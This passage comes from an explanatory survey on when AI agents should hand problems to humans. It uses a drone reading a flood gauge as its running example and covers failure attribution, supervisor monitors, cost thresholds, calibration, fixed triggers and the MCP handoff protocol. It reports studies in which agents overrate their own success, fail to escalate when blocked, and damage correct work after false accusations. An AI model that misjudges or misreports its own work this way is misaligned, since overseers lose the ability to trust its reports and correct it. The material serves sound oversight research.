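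Researchers have tested a related skill called failure attribution, in which a model reads the record of a failed run and names the step that caused the failure. The usual test set, Who&When, has 184 runs, all of which failed, as *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) notes. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on it in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. GPT-5.6 Terra did best on short runs, which averaged nine steps, naming the right step 52% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 did best on longer runs, which averaged 29 steps, with 39%. The percentages for the longer runs are all multiples of 1/28, so the 39% is probably 11 of 28 runs, too small a sample to rank the models reliably.

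Finding the agent responsible for a failure is easier than finding the step where it went wrong. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of the longer runs but the right step in only 36%. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also found much lower accuracy for steps than for agents across all the methods it compared. Identifying the agent may be enough to call in a human. A supervisor that knows only that the drone's AI worker went wrong somewhere could still send the photos to the hydrologist.

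The definition of the failing step affects how useful an alarm would be. Zheng and colleagues define it as the earliest step whose error led to the wrong outcome. In the bridge example, this is when the worker misreads the gauge. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines it as the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. The worker could still recheck the photo after misreading the gauge, so under this definition the failing step is submitting the number. A supervisor has to raise the alarm between the misreading and the submission to save the reading, and in a quick microtask the two may be seconds apart.

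Using a model's internal activity could improve failure detection somewhat. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of seven small open models, and these classifiers located the failing step much better than the models did when asked. On short runs with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the classifier's accuracy was 48%, while the model's was at most 14%. Feeding an internal signal back into the model's answer raised the model's accuracy to 30%. Both methods require access to the model's internals, which operators don't have for most of the strongest models.

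None of these scores measures whether a supervisor would notice a failure, because the models were told that every run had failed. A real supervisor would mostly watch successful runs, so false alarms would matter a great deal. As an invented example, suppose 50 of 1,000 gauge readings are wrong, and the supervisor flags 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. It would raise 135 alarms, of which only 40 would be real. False alarms outnumber real ones in this way whenever failures are rare and the supervisor is only fairly accurate.

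Some failures also lie outside any one agent's work. MAST, a taxonomy based on more than 1,600 records of multi-agent runs, distinguishes 14 kinds of failure. In its summary of MAST, *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) says that poor coordination and flawed system design do as much harm as errors by individual models. The missing message from the AI supervisor to the AI manager would be a design failure, since it could leave the gauge unread even if every agent followed its instructions.

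### Would the supervisor make the same mistake?

A supervisor that runs on the same model as the worker may misread the same photos in the same way, because both learned from the same data and process images identically. Seeing the worker's answer may also bias the supervisor toward it. Suppose the worker misreads ten photos in a hundred. If the supervisor independently misses one error in ten, one wrong reading gets through, but if it repeats the worker's mistake on seven of the ten photos, seven get through and the campaign has paid for a check that catches only three.

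HiL-Bench offers indirect evidence for this. Failure patterns were stable within a model family across both kinds of task, and the two GPT models both tended to act on wrong beliefs without asking. A GPT supervisor might therefore not notice a problem when a GPT worker picks one of two scales and continues. However, models with similar habits may still make different errors, and HiL-Bench didn't test whether one model could catch another's mistakes. *HiL-Dynamics* found that the same model could explore and ask quite differently in different software, so a supervisor with its own tools and instructions might not behave like the worker.

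Using a different model family for the supervisor seems sensible, but it doesn't guarantee that the supervisor will catch the worker's errors. In HiL-Bench, failures looked more alike across model families on the software tasks than on the database tasks. Changing what the supervisor sees would probably help more. It could read the photo before receiving the worker's number, or look at a second photo from another angle, since a metre mark hidden behind a branch will mislead any model that has only one photo.

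### Checks outside the agents

Some checks don't need a language model. A timeout catches a worker that can't report anything because it has crashed or lost its connection. A counter catches a drone taking its fourth photo from the same spot. A range check rejects a reading of 34 metres from a gauge that only goes up to six. These rules take little compute and can catch errors that a model would miss.

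Chen and colleagues tested a monitor of this kind on Qwen3-Coder-30B, which rarely asked for help on its own. The monitor checked the tool outputs for combinations such as a refused edit, a file owned by the system administrator and a failed attempt to change the permissions. It then reminded the agent to review what it could still do and offered a partly completed request for help. With the monitor, the agent escalated in 42.5% of the runs that needed it, up from 16.3%. A script removed the obstacle after an escalation, and the agent's task completion rate rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. Performance on unobstructed tasks barely changed. However, the agent still made the final decision, and it didn't escalate in more than half of the blocked runs. At the bridge, the software could instead send the alarm straight to the AI supervisor.

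Rules can catch some confident misreadings too, if they use information that the worker didn't. A level of 2.4 metres passes the range check, but if the previous hour's reading was 3.2 metres and the river is rising, a drop of 80 centimetres is suspicious. A gauge upstream could provide a similar comparison. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* describes AgentRx, a system that does something similar for agents' actions. One model writes conditions that a correct run should meet, the system tests each step against them, and a second model judges the results.

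These checks have two weaknesses in a flood. Water levels can jump, so a rule that flags sudden changes will also flag correct readings, including some of the most important ones. And if the worker has confused the metre marks since its first flight, every reading is a metre too low but the hourly changes look normal.

To find errors like that, someone has to look at readings that raised no alarm. CrowdWater does this with volunteers who check each other's water levels, and a campaign run by agents could send a random sample of its photos to people. With 50 wrong readings in 1,000, checking one photo in 20 would find two or three of them on average. The other 47 or so would remain uncorrected, but the campaign's managers would learn that the alarms were missing errors, and a person who saw a consistent one-metre error would easily recognise it.

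## When is it worth calling a human?

An alarm is only evidence that something may be wrong. Calling an expert after every alarm would waste a lot of expert time, but ignoring alarms would lead the campaign to publish wrong water levels. Zhu and colleagues give no rule for when to call, but statisticians have used one for similar problems since the 1950s. It compares the value of the human's time with the average loss from letting the agent carry on. The arithmetic is easy, but estimating how likely the agent is to be right is much harder, and the success of most of the experiments below depends on it.

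### The basic rule

Suppose an AI worker has read the gauge and has a chance $p$ of being right. A human's time costs $c$, and an error that nobody corrects costs $w$. Assume for now that the human always gets the right answer. Handing over then costs $c$ for certain, while submitting the agent's reading costs $(1-p)w$ on average. Handing over is cheaper when

$$c < (1-p)w, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p < 1-\frac{c}{w}.$$

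The right-hand side of the second inequality is the escalation threshold. If sending someone to the bridge costs 100 and a wrong level costs 400, the threshold is 0.75. A worker with a 70% chance of being right should hand the task to a human, because submitting would cost 120 on average. A worker with an 80% chance should submit, at an average cost of 80. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so the units could be euros or minutes. If an error costs less than the human's time, as it might for one noise reading on a quiet street, the threshold is below zero and the worker should not call anyone.

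DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that this threshold gives the lowest average cost if the agent is calibrated, meaning that it is right 80% of the time when it gives itself an 80% chance. They also prove that a constant bias in the agent's estimates always adds cost, and that a larger bias adds more. An agent that overrates itself by 15 points behaves as if the threshold were 0.60 instead of 0.75. It would keep the reading with a 70% chance of being right, at an average cost of 120, when a call would have cost 100. An agent that underrates itself sends people to the bridge for readings it could have handled.

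### When the human can be wrong too

Now let the human be right with chance $h$. Handing over costs $c$ plus the average cost of the human's own errors, so it pays when

$$c + (1-h)w < (1-p)w, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p < h-\frac{c}{w}.$$

With $h = 0.9$ and the same costs as before, the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.65. The worker with a 70% chance should now submit its reading, since a call would cost 140 on average and submitting still costs 120.

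The rule comes from selective prediction, the study of programs that may decline to answer. Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, trace the idea to C. K. Chow's work on optical character recognition in 1957 and 1970. Learning to defer, a later field, also models the person who takes over when the program declines. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag jointly train a function that predicts the answer and another that decides whether the program or the expert should give it. If the expert's time is free, the best rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the program to be right, which is the formula above with $c = 0$.

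An expert's $h$ can fall as they get tired. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. If a hydrologist's accuracy dropped by as much, the threshold in the gauge example would fall from 0.65 to about 0.54. Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks the expert's recent record and defers less when that record worsens. The system beat standard methods on three tasks, though the experts were simulated.

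The choice of which cases to send to people can also affect their accuracy. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) found that standard deferral methods hand over a disproportionate share of whatever is rare in their training data. In its experiment, 226 people classified galaxy images that such a method had deferred. Those who saw mostly one type of galaxy were less accurate on that type than those who saw a balanced mix, probably because they expected more variety and began to doubt correct answers. The same could well happen to volunteers who check gauge photos, since the task is similar. If nearly every photo they receive shows a record flood, some may start marking real floods as errors.

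### Two fallbacks instead of one

The crowdsensing design has two kinds of help, but the published rules above cover only one. The extension below is an original derivation, not a published result.

Let remote advice cost $a$ and solve the problem with chance $q$. Let emergency work cost $b$ and always succeed. If the campaign tries advice first, it always pays $a$, and it also pays $b$ in the share $1-q$ of cases where the advice fails. Trying advice first is therefore cheaper than going straight to emergency mode when

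$$a + (1-q)b < b, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad a < qb.$$

Suppose advice costs 10 and works 70% of the time, while an emergency visit costs 100. Advice should come first because it avoids an average of $0.7 \times 100 = 70$ in visit costs, far more than the 10 it costs. The average cost of help is then $10 + 0.3 \times 100 = 40$. Using this average as $c$ in the basic rule, with an error cost of 400, gives a threshold of $1 - 40/400 = 0.90$.

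| Help available | Average cost of handing over | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 130 | 0.675 |
| Emergency mode only | 100 | 0.75 |
| Advice, then emergency mode if needed | 40 | 0.90 |

The first row includes the cost of the errors that remain when advice fails and nobody can go to the site. Calling for help is worthwhile much more often when both advice and site visits are available than when only one is, because the cheaper advice resolves most problems and the more expensive visits resolve the rest.

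With these costs, advice is worth trying if it works more than one time in ten. This low threshold supports the order Zhu and colleagues chose. But the chance that advice will work depends on the failure. If a tree has knocked the gauge over, advice will almost never work, and the supervisor should go straight to emergency mode.

A consultation also causes a delay, which costs $d$ whether or not the advice works. Seeking advice first then costs $a + d + (1-q)b$, which beats emergency mode only if $d < qb - a$. In the example, $d$ must be below $70 - 10 = 60$.

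| Delay cost | Average cost with advice first | Better first step | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | Advice | 0.90 |
| 30 | 70 | Advice | 0.825 |
| 60 | 100 | Either | 0.75 |
| 90 | 130 | Emergency mode | 0.75 |

The campaign should not ask a human for advice if the delay cost is above 60. For a half-hour call, the delay cost may be almost zero while the river is rising slowly, but it could easily exceed 60 when the city is about to decide whether to evacuate a street. If the delay only does harm when the advice fails, the limit rises to 200.

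The derivation also assumes that the system notices when advice has failed. Suppose half of the failures go unnoticed, for example because the drone gets a sharp photo and the worker still misreads it. Each unnoticed failure costs 400 instead of 100, so the average cost of trying advice first rises from 40 to 85. Advice remains the better first step as long as fewer than two-thirds of its failures go unnoticed.

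Using an amateur may make emergency mode much cheaper, but the amateur's errors offset some of the savings. A resident who charges 15 for the trip and misreads one gauge in ten, at 400 per misreading, costs $15 + 0.1 \times 400 = 55$ on average. Replacing $b$ with 55 in the formula, advice first costs 26.5, so it is still better to consult the hydrologist before sending the resident. If the resident never made mistakes, the two options would cost nearly the same, at 14.5 for advice first and 15 for going straight to the resident.

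The closest published system is one Fanconi and van der Schaar built for answering questions. A small model answers first, a larger model takes over if the small one's confidence is too low, and a human expert answers if the uncertainty is still too high. Each handover has its own threshold, which the system adjusts as it learns the right answers to the questions it passed on. In most of their tests on science and medical questions, the cascade was more accurate than a single model and cost less. These results support trying cheaper help first, but the system has only one human level, so they don't show when to ask a person for advice and when to send someone to the site.

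### Do language models follow the rule?

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models from four families on recorded human decisions. The models predicted whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would find a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user would rate higher. A fifth dataset, on moral dilemmas for driverless cars, served as a secondary check. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate to a human. In most runs the prompt included an accuracy figure, such as that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. Including this figure separated a model's willingness to escalate from its beliefs about its own ability.

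A model's implicit threshold is the accuracy at which it would escalate half of the time. The estimated thresholds ranged from about 53% to over 100%. A figure over 100% means that the model would escalate more than half of its decisions even if it were certain to be right. Neither size nor family predicted the threshold, which was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. Replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano could therefore multiply a campaign's calls to experts, even if the river and the instructions stayed the same.

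Without the accuracy figure, the models had to estimate their own accuracy, and they were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). An average can hide these errors. GPT-5-mini put its overall accuracy at 80%, close to the true 78%, but it underrated itself by up to 38 points on loans and overrated itself by up to 27 on toxic comments, so the basic rule would go wrong on both tasks.

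DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating. At that ratio, a model should escalate when its answer is less than 75% likely to be right. The researchers counted how often each model made the better choice between answering and escalating.

| Setting | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figure only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With cost information | 63.9% | 75.8% |
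| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Neither reasoning nor cost information alone helped the Qwen model. Reasoning improved its predictions but made it escalate less, and without reasoning it made little use of the costs. A supervisor's instructions should therefore state the cost of an error and the cost of calling a human, and the model needs to be able to reason through the comparison.

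Fine-tuning, or further training on worked examples, did better still. The examples showed Qwen3.5-9B how to take the accuracy from the prompt, calculate the expected cost of acting and compare it with the cost of escalating. The model then made the right choice every time on all four main datasets, including one it had not trained on. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the accuracy figure, performance on the two datasets they checked fell to about 84%.

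That number overstates the model's performance because it averages over six cost ratios, some of them easy. Training had taught the model the decision rule but not its own accuracy, so when it had no figure to read, it made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and then did the arithmetic correctly. If an error costs 50 times as much as a call, the threshold is 98%, and any accuracy in that range leads to the same decision. At a cost ratio of 4, the threshold is 75%, so the exact accuracy matters, and the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time, which is close to guessing.

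Someone therefore has to supply the agent's accuracy from outside. A campaign could estimate it from the random checks described earlier by recording how often people agree with the agent's readings in clear weather, in rain and at night. This takes a fair number of checks. With 100 checked readings in one condition and a true accuracy of 75%, the estimate would typically be off by about four points and could easily be off by eight, so it would not reliably distinguish 70% from 80%.

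The experiment applies only partly to gauge readings. Each decision had two possible answers, no agent used tools, and the recorded human choice always counted as correct. The models were also smaller or older than today's best. Still, the large differences between models from the same family are a good reason to measure the threshold of whichever model a campaign plans to use.

### How well do agents know their own chances?

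Agents doing longer jobs have also badly overrated themselves. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models of early 2026 the same 100 hard programming tasks. A second copy of each model then reviewed the work and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
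| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

With a threshold of 0.60, the average estimate from each of these models would be too high to trigger a call to a human, even though most of the work was wrong. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 points.

A simple statistical correction fitted to known outcomes removed nearly all of the average error in GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates. But the correction doesn't change how the estimates rank the tasks, and that ranking was poor. Given one successful and one failed task, the GPT reviewer rated the successful one higher only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After the correction, most estimates are near 35%, so the rule leads to the same decision for almost every task and is little better than always calling an expert or never calling one.

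Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates partway through, when a call could still save time. Confidence fell as the work went on in 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, but by nearly the same amount whether the run eventually succeeded or failed. A supervisor that called the hydrologist whenever a worker became less confident would mostly be responding to how long the worker had been running, rather than to its chance of failing.

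Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* They offered models nine programming contracts in sequence. Each contract earned a dollar if the model succeeded and lost a dollar if it failed. They chose the tasks so that each model could do about half. The models chose roughly rationally given their estimates of their own success, but those estimates were too high, so they accepted too many contracts. Several Claude Sonnet models earned considerably more after seeing some of their own failures, mainly because they became more selective. An AI worker might benefit in the same way from a record of its past misreadings.

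Newer models have since overtaken the ones behind these results, and the rise in HiL-Bench scores suggests that agents' estimates may have improved too. However, Barkan and colleagues found that newer and larger models were generally no better at identifying which tasks they could do, with Claude models as the exception.

### Deciding while the work is under way

The basic rule covers a single decision: whether to call a human about a finished answer. But a drone's AI worker could instead call during the task, after the first bad photo, the second or the tenth. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) treats the choice of when to call as an optimal-stopping problem, in which someone who receives information gradually must decide when to stop waiting and act.

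In Shaikh's model, a small "junior" language model writes an answer step by step and can hand over to a stronger "senior" model at any point. It keeps a running estimate $p_t$ of the chance that its finished answer will be right. The estimate comes from signals such as how uncertain the model is about its next word, combined in a way learned from past runs with known outcomes. Let each step cost $k$, let there be $T$ steps in all, and write $h$, $c$ and $w$ for the senior's accuracy, the cost of handing over and the cost of a wrong answer. If the junior's only choice at step $t$ is to hand over now or finish alone, it should hand over when

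$$p_t < h-\frac{c}{w}+\frac{(T-t)k}{w}.$$

The last term is the cost of the steps that remain. It disappears at the final step and leaves the rule from before.

This comparison leaves out a third choice, which is to take one more step and then decide. The extra step may show that the answer is going well, or that it's hopeless. To value that information, Shaikh works backwards from the last step, where the cost of each option is known. At the step before, the junior compares handing over immediately with paying for one more step and then choosing the best option. Repeating this back to the start gives a separate threshold for each step. The proof assumes that the signals are independent of one another given the outcome, which Shaikh admits is false for real language models.

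The threshold can both rise and fall over time. In a simulation with 40 steps and a small penalty per step, it stayed between 0.02 and 0.08 until the end, then jumped to 0.75. Waiting carried almost no penalty, so the junior handed over early only if it was nearly sure to fail. When the penalty per step was ten times as large, the threshold was about 1.0 for the first 20 steps, which means handing over at once. It later dipped to around 0.20 and rose again.

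The same reasoning applies to the drone. If another photo takes a minute and little battery, the worker should usually try again before disturbing the hydrologist. If each attempt uses a fifth of the battery, or the city needs the water level within ten minutes, calling immediately may be better.

### Better estimates or a better rule?

Shaikh's main claim is that calibration matters more than the decision rule. The theoretical support is a bound on how much errors in the junior's estimate can add to the cost of the decision. If the junior uses the threshold in the formula above, they add at most $w$ times their average size. With an error cost $w$ of 400 and estimates that are off by 10 percentage points on average, they add at most 40.

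In the simulation of 40,000 questions, the full schedule of thresholds reached 96.0% accuracy and handed over 40% of the questions. One constant threshold, tuned to the same cost, reached 95.8%. Shaikh then disguised 30% of the failures so that their signals looked like those of successes. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the junior handed over less often because the disguised failures gave no signal to do so. These confident errors therefore lowered accuracy by 9.5 points, while the complicated schedule added 0.2 points over a good constant threshold.

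A bad rule for calling a human can still do harm. The simple formula ignores the value of waiting. It handed 68% of the questions to humans and reached only 93.4%, at a higher cost. Shaikh designed the simulated world to fit the theory, so these results can't show how real agents behave.

A first test on real models used 257 short programming tasks, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as the junior and a 7-billion-parameter one as the senior. The junior solved 62.3% of the tasks alone. With a constant threshold, it handed over 37% of them, on average less than a third of the way through its answer, and the pair solved 74.7%. The two models together generated slightly less text than the junior did alone, because the junior stopped early on many answers that would have failed. Deciding only after the junior had finished each answer gave about the same accuracy as handing over early, but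 took 41% more text than the junior alone. These counts weight text from both models equally, although the larger one costs more to run. The test covered only one pair of small, old models and did not try the changing thresholds, so the most original part of the theory remains untested on a real agent.

The senior solved 80.9% of all the tasks but only 54 (55.7%) of the 97 that the junior had failed, because tasks that were hard for the junior were often hard for the senior too. A campaign that estimated $h$ from its hydrologist's work on ordinary photos would therefore overestimate how well the hydrologist would do on the ones the agent had failed.

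### What changes when the helper is a person?

Shaikh's junior hands over permanently and receives an answer in seconds. Calling a person costs far more than a few extra steps of computing, which strengthens the case for letting the agent try again first. The estimated cost of a call should also include the time it takes to understand the problem, and it rises when *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) adds the effect of a queue of waiting cases. But a person may fail on different cases from a language model. A hydrologist who knows the river might correct many readings that a larger model from the same family would also get wrong.

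In parallel mode, the agent also gets the task back after receiving advice. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes deferring a decision from asking a clarifying question, which leaves the agent in control. Advice only helps if the agent can follow it, so $q$ in the two-fallback formula is the chance that the hydrologist is right and the agent carries out the advice correctly. If each happens 85% of the time, advice works only about 72% of the time.

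Timing matters more when actions have lasting effects. The same survey notes that help is worth most before the agent commits to an action, and less as side effects build up. A hydrologist can stop a drone from flying under a bridge in high wind, but can do little after it has crashed into a pier.

Learning the agent's accuracy is also harder, because a campaign can tell whether a reading was right only after a person checks it. Saketos and colleagues studied this problem with simulated experts who are always right. If the worker gets the first few night-time photos right by luck, the system rates it as accurate at night and stops sending those photos to people, so no later checks correct the rating. Their method avoids this by using a deliberately low estimate of accuracy until enough cases have been checked, which means it calls people more often at the start. A campaign could do the same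 in its first weeks and keep some random checks running afterwards.

### Fixed triggers

Many agent builders avoid much of this estimation by using fixed triggers. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends handing over to a human when the agent exceeds a limit on retries or actions, and requiring human oversight for sensitive, irreversible or high-stakes actions. The agent-to-human protocol in *A2H* (2026) has similar triggers for irreversible actions and for agents that loop or run out of steps, and adds one for low confidence.

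The formula explains why fixed triggers work for actions that could do great damage. Suppose that flying low over a crowd could cause damage of 100,000 and that a human's approval costs 10. The threshold is then 0.9999, so to act alone, the agent would have to fail less than once in 10,000 flights. No campaign has enough records to establish that, so it's simpler to always ask.

A limit on retries is a rough way of estimating $p$. In an invented example, 80% of unreadable photos have a temporary cause, such as spray, and each retry then works half of the time. The other 20% have a lasting cause, and no retry works. The first retry has a 40% chance of success, which falls to 33% after one failed retry, 25% after two and 17% after three. A limit of three retries captures most of this decline without relying on the agent's judgment. That is an advantage because the stuck agents tested by Chen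 and colleagues carried on long after they had enough evidence to stop. A fixed budget of time or battery instead guarantees that a human still has time to act.

Fixed triggers are also easy to test, and a change of model doesn't alter them. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested both a fixed and an estimated trigger on agents that damage correct work after a user falsely accuses them of a mistake. A fixed gate held back every irreversible action until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed a second time, and it reduced the damage by about 72%. A gate that switched on only when the conversation showed signs that the agent was accepting a false accusation reduced it by about 74%. The estimated trigger was barely better at preventing harm, though it should interrupt people less in ordinary sessions.

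### The case for estimates

The main weakness of fixed triggers is that they interrupt people too often. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) uses the term "approval fatigue" for what happens when users get too many requests and start approving them without thinking. In the formula, every unnecessary call lowers $h$ for the necessary ones. If a rule makes the hydrologist approve each of 1,000 drone flights, the hydrologist could end up not properly checking any of them.

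Deciding what counts as irreversible takes judgement as well. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes by how they can be reversed or compensated for, and the default is to consult a human about the top three. It also warns that an action can do serious harm before anyone compensates for it, so the classes can't replace an assessment of severity. For example, anyone can correct a wrong water level in a database in seconds, but by then the city may already have relied on it to keep a road open.

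*Magentic-UI* (2025), a system in which an agent and a user share control of a web browser, combines fixed rules with a language model's judgment. Its developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The system always asks the user to approve the first type and never the third. A fixed rule would be wrong too often for the middle type, such as clicking a button, so a language model judges whether the particular action needs approval.

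Estimates that are too unreliable to use as probabilities may still rank cases usefully. *LEASH* (2026), a system in which a weaker computer-use agent hands over to a stronger one, sets its thresholds so that a chosen share of reference tasks would trigger a handover. Similarly, a campaign whose experts have time for 15% of microtasks could send them the most doubtful ones. However, a threshold set in calm weather would produce far more calls to experts in a storm. Holding the share at 15% would avoid that but leave many doubtful readings unchecked when errors do the most harm.

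For the bridge, fixed triggers would suit flights near people, a third unreadable photo and a low battery. They would miss a confident misreading of a sharp photo, but a threshold based on checked readings might catch it. If past checks show that the worker reads only 70% of gauges correctly when a branch hides part of the scale, and the threshold is 90%, every such photo should go to a person, whatever confidence the worker reports.

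## How is the problem explained to the human, and how does the answer get back?

Once the AI supervisor decides to call the hydrologist, it has to turn three bad photos into a question, and the hydrologist's answer into instructions the drone can follow. Zhu and colleagues divide this kind of conversation into problem detection, problem explanation and problem solving. They took these stages from an earlier study of source search, which means locating the source of something like a gas leak. Their paper contains no sample message. It also doesn't cover pausing the task while the human thinks or checking that the solution worked, both of which a working system needs.

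### Pausing the task

The drone can land while it waits, but its software has to record what the drone was doing so that the answer reaches the right task. Two open standards for agent software cover this.

Google launched the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) so that agents could pass tasks to one another, and each task has a status. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* documentation lists "input required" as an interrupted state and "completed" and "failed" as terminal states, so an AI worker that can't read the gauge can ask for help without ending the task. The worker sends a question, waits for whoever assigned the task to reply, and then resumes, as the teaching site VIPS explains. In the crowdsensing design, the AI manager assigns microtasks, so it would have to forward the question to the AI supervisor.

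The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools, covers the step to a person. Its "elicitation" feature lets a tool ask the application's user for information partway through a job. Since July 2026, the exchange has worked as follows, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests*:

1. The application calls a tool, for example to photograph the gauge.
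2. The tool finds that it needs a human decision. It ends the call with the result "input required", the question and, usually, a block of saved state.
3. The application puts the question to the person.
4. The application repeats the original call, attaching the answer and an exact copy of the saved state.
5. The tool continues from the saved state and returns the photo, or asks for more information.

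The Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests* guide explains that in the older version, the tool sent its question back while the first call was still running. In the new version, no connection has to stay open while the hydrologist studies the photos, which helps when a storm keeps interrupting the network. A Model Context Protocol (2026) post on the new version adds that a tool may send a question only while it is processing a request, so every question a person receives results from something they or their agent started.

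A tool might still reject advice that arrives 40 minutes later, because the specification recommends, for security, that saved state expire after a short time. Expiry doesn't prevent an application from using the same saved state twice, so a tool that must act only once has to enforce this itself. Otherwise, one answer from the hydrologist could launch two flights.

Saved state can also be out of date by the time the answer arrives. It might show the drone at the pier with 12 minutes of battery left, when the drone has since landed and the river has risen. The AI worker should check its position, battery and view again before it acts on the advice.

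### What should the message contain?

An elicitation request must include a message explaining why the tool needs the information, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) specification. Whoever builds the system has to decide what counts as a good explanation. Here is a bad one for the flood gauge:

> The drone has a problem at the bridge and could not complete its task. The water level is probably 2.4 metres. Submit this reading or try again?

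The hydrologist can't tell what went wrong or how much time is left, and has no photo to look at. The message offers a guess without evidence, and only two choices. A busy hydrologist may well just approve the 2.4 metres. A better message would be:

> The drone cannot get a readable photo of the staff gauge on the east pier of Mill Bridge. The city needs the 3 p.m. level by 3:30. Three photos from 5 metres away show a brown smear where the scale should be. A photo from 40 metres away, taken on the approach, is sharp but too distant to read. All four are below, with the last readable photo, from 2 p.m. The cause of the smear is unknown. The drone can zoom, approach from either bank and fly for 12 more minutes, but it cannot fly under the bridge. What should it try next? If you can read the level in any of these photos, please send the level and say how sure you are. If nobody replies by 3:10,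 the drone will land and another hydrologist will receive this request.

The photo from 40 metres is probably the most useful detail, because it suggests that the camera works and that something near the pier is spoiling the picture, which points to spray. A supervisor that summarised the problem as "all photos unreadable" would have left this detail out.

Sending the human everything can also lead to mistakes. In *Dropping the Baton?* (2019), Li, Manns and colleagues hired 325 crowd workers to solve a fictional terrorist plot in five steps, starting with 15 documents. In the first step, workers judged which documents were relevant. Those who saw one document at a time found seven of the ten relevant ones, and those who saw three at a time found nine. Those who saw all 15 found all ten, but they also accepted four of the five irrelevant ones.

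In the second step, workers extracted important facts from the documents that had passed the first. Those who received the whole set at once completely ignored five of the relevant documents. Only two or three people worked on the whole set in each of these steps, so the numbers are rough, but they support sending the hydrologist a few chosen photos and providing the full flight log on request.

An MCP form can't show these photos because its message is text and the specification discourages clickable links in form requests. The campaign's own app would have to display them next to the form.

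### Should the supervisor suggest solutions?

Zhu and colleagues want the supervisor to offer possible solutions. This could save time, because a hydrologist may not know what a drone can do. But it also risks anchoring, in which people stay too close to the first answer they see.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested a simple version of this with photos from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. An AI system judged whether each photo contained an animal and deferred to a human when it was unsure. 198 people each judged 80 deferred photos, 20 with each of four messages. The researchers chose the photos so that the AI's prediction was right for exactly half.

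| Message shown with the photo | Human accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The AI deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | about 56% |
| Both | about 59% |

The two approximate figures are derived from averages in the paper. Telling people that the AI had deferred improved their accuracy by 3.5 percentage points, perhaps because they expected a hard photo and concentrated more. Showing them the AI's prediction made them less accurate, with or without the deferral notice.

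The harm came from the photos the AI had misjudged. On those, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, worse than guessing and 8.7 points lower than with no message. On photos the AI had judged correctly, its prediction raised their accuracy by only 5.1 points. Bondi and colleagues explain that people already tended to agree with the AI when it was right, so its prediction had less room to help. People also followed the AI more when they were less sure of their own judgement.

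These two effects give a rough rule for when to show the AI's answer. If the AI is right in a share $r$ of the cases it hands over, and the effects stay the same size, showing its answer improves human accuracy when

$$5.1r - 8.7(1-r) > 0, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad r > \frac{8.7}{13.8} \approx 0.63.$$

Across the full test set, the AI was right on 57.7% of the photos it deferred, so showing its prediction would have done slight harm. A campaign with an escalation threshold of 0.90 would hand over many readings that have an 80% chance of being right. Showing the AI's answer might help on average for those readings, but it would probably do harm for a smeared photo.

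The experiment's results apply only partly here. The participants were mostly not specialists, and the AI gave them a label without reasons. Two experts who work with the wildlife photos took the same survey, and the deferral notice helped both, but the other effects differed slightly. Bondi and colleagues warn that the exact pattern probably won't hold for every task. An LLM could write a persuasive argument for a wrong reading. That argument might anchor people more strongly than a label, but it might also expose the mistake.

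Suggested repairs, such as flying lower or using the other bank, don't tell the hydrologist what the gauge shows, as a suggested reading would, but they can still limit the solutions the hydrologist considers. In the flood example, the solution was to stay further back and zoom in, which the supervisor had not suggested. The better message above therefore lists what the drone can do and asks for the hydrologist's own idea. The supervisor can add its suggestions after the hydrologist replies, or immediately if time is very short.

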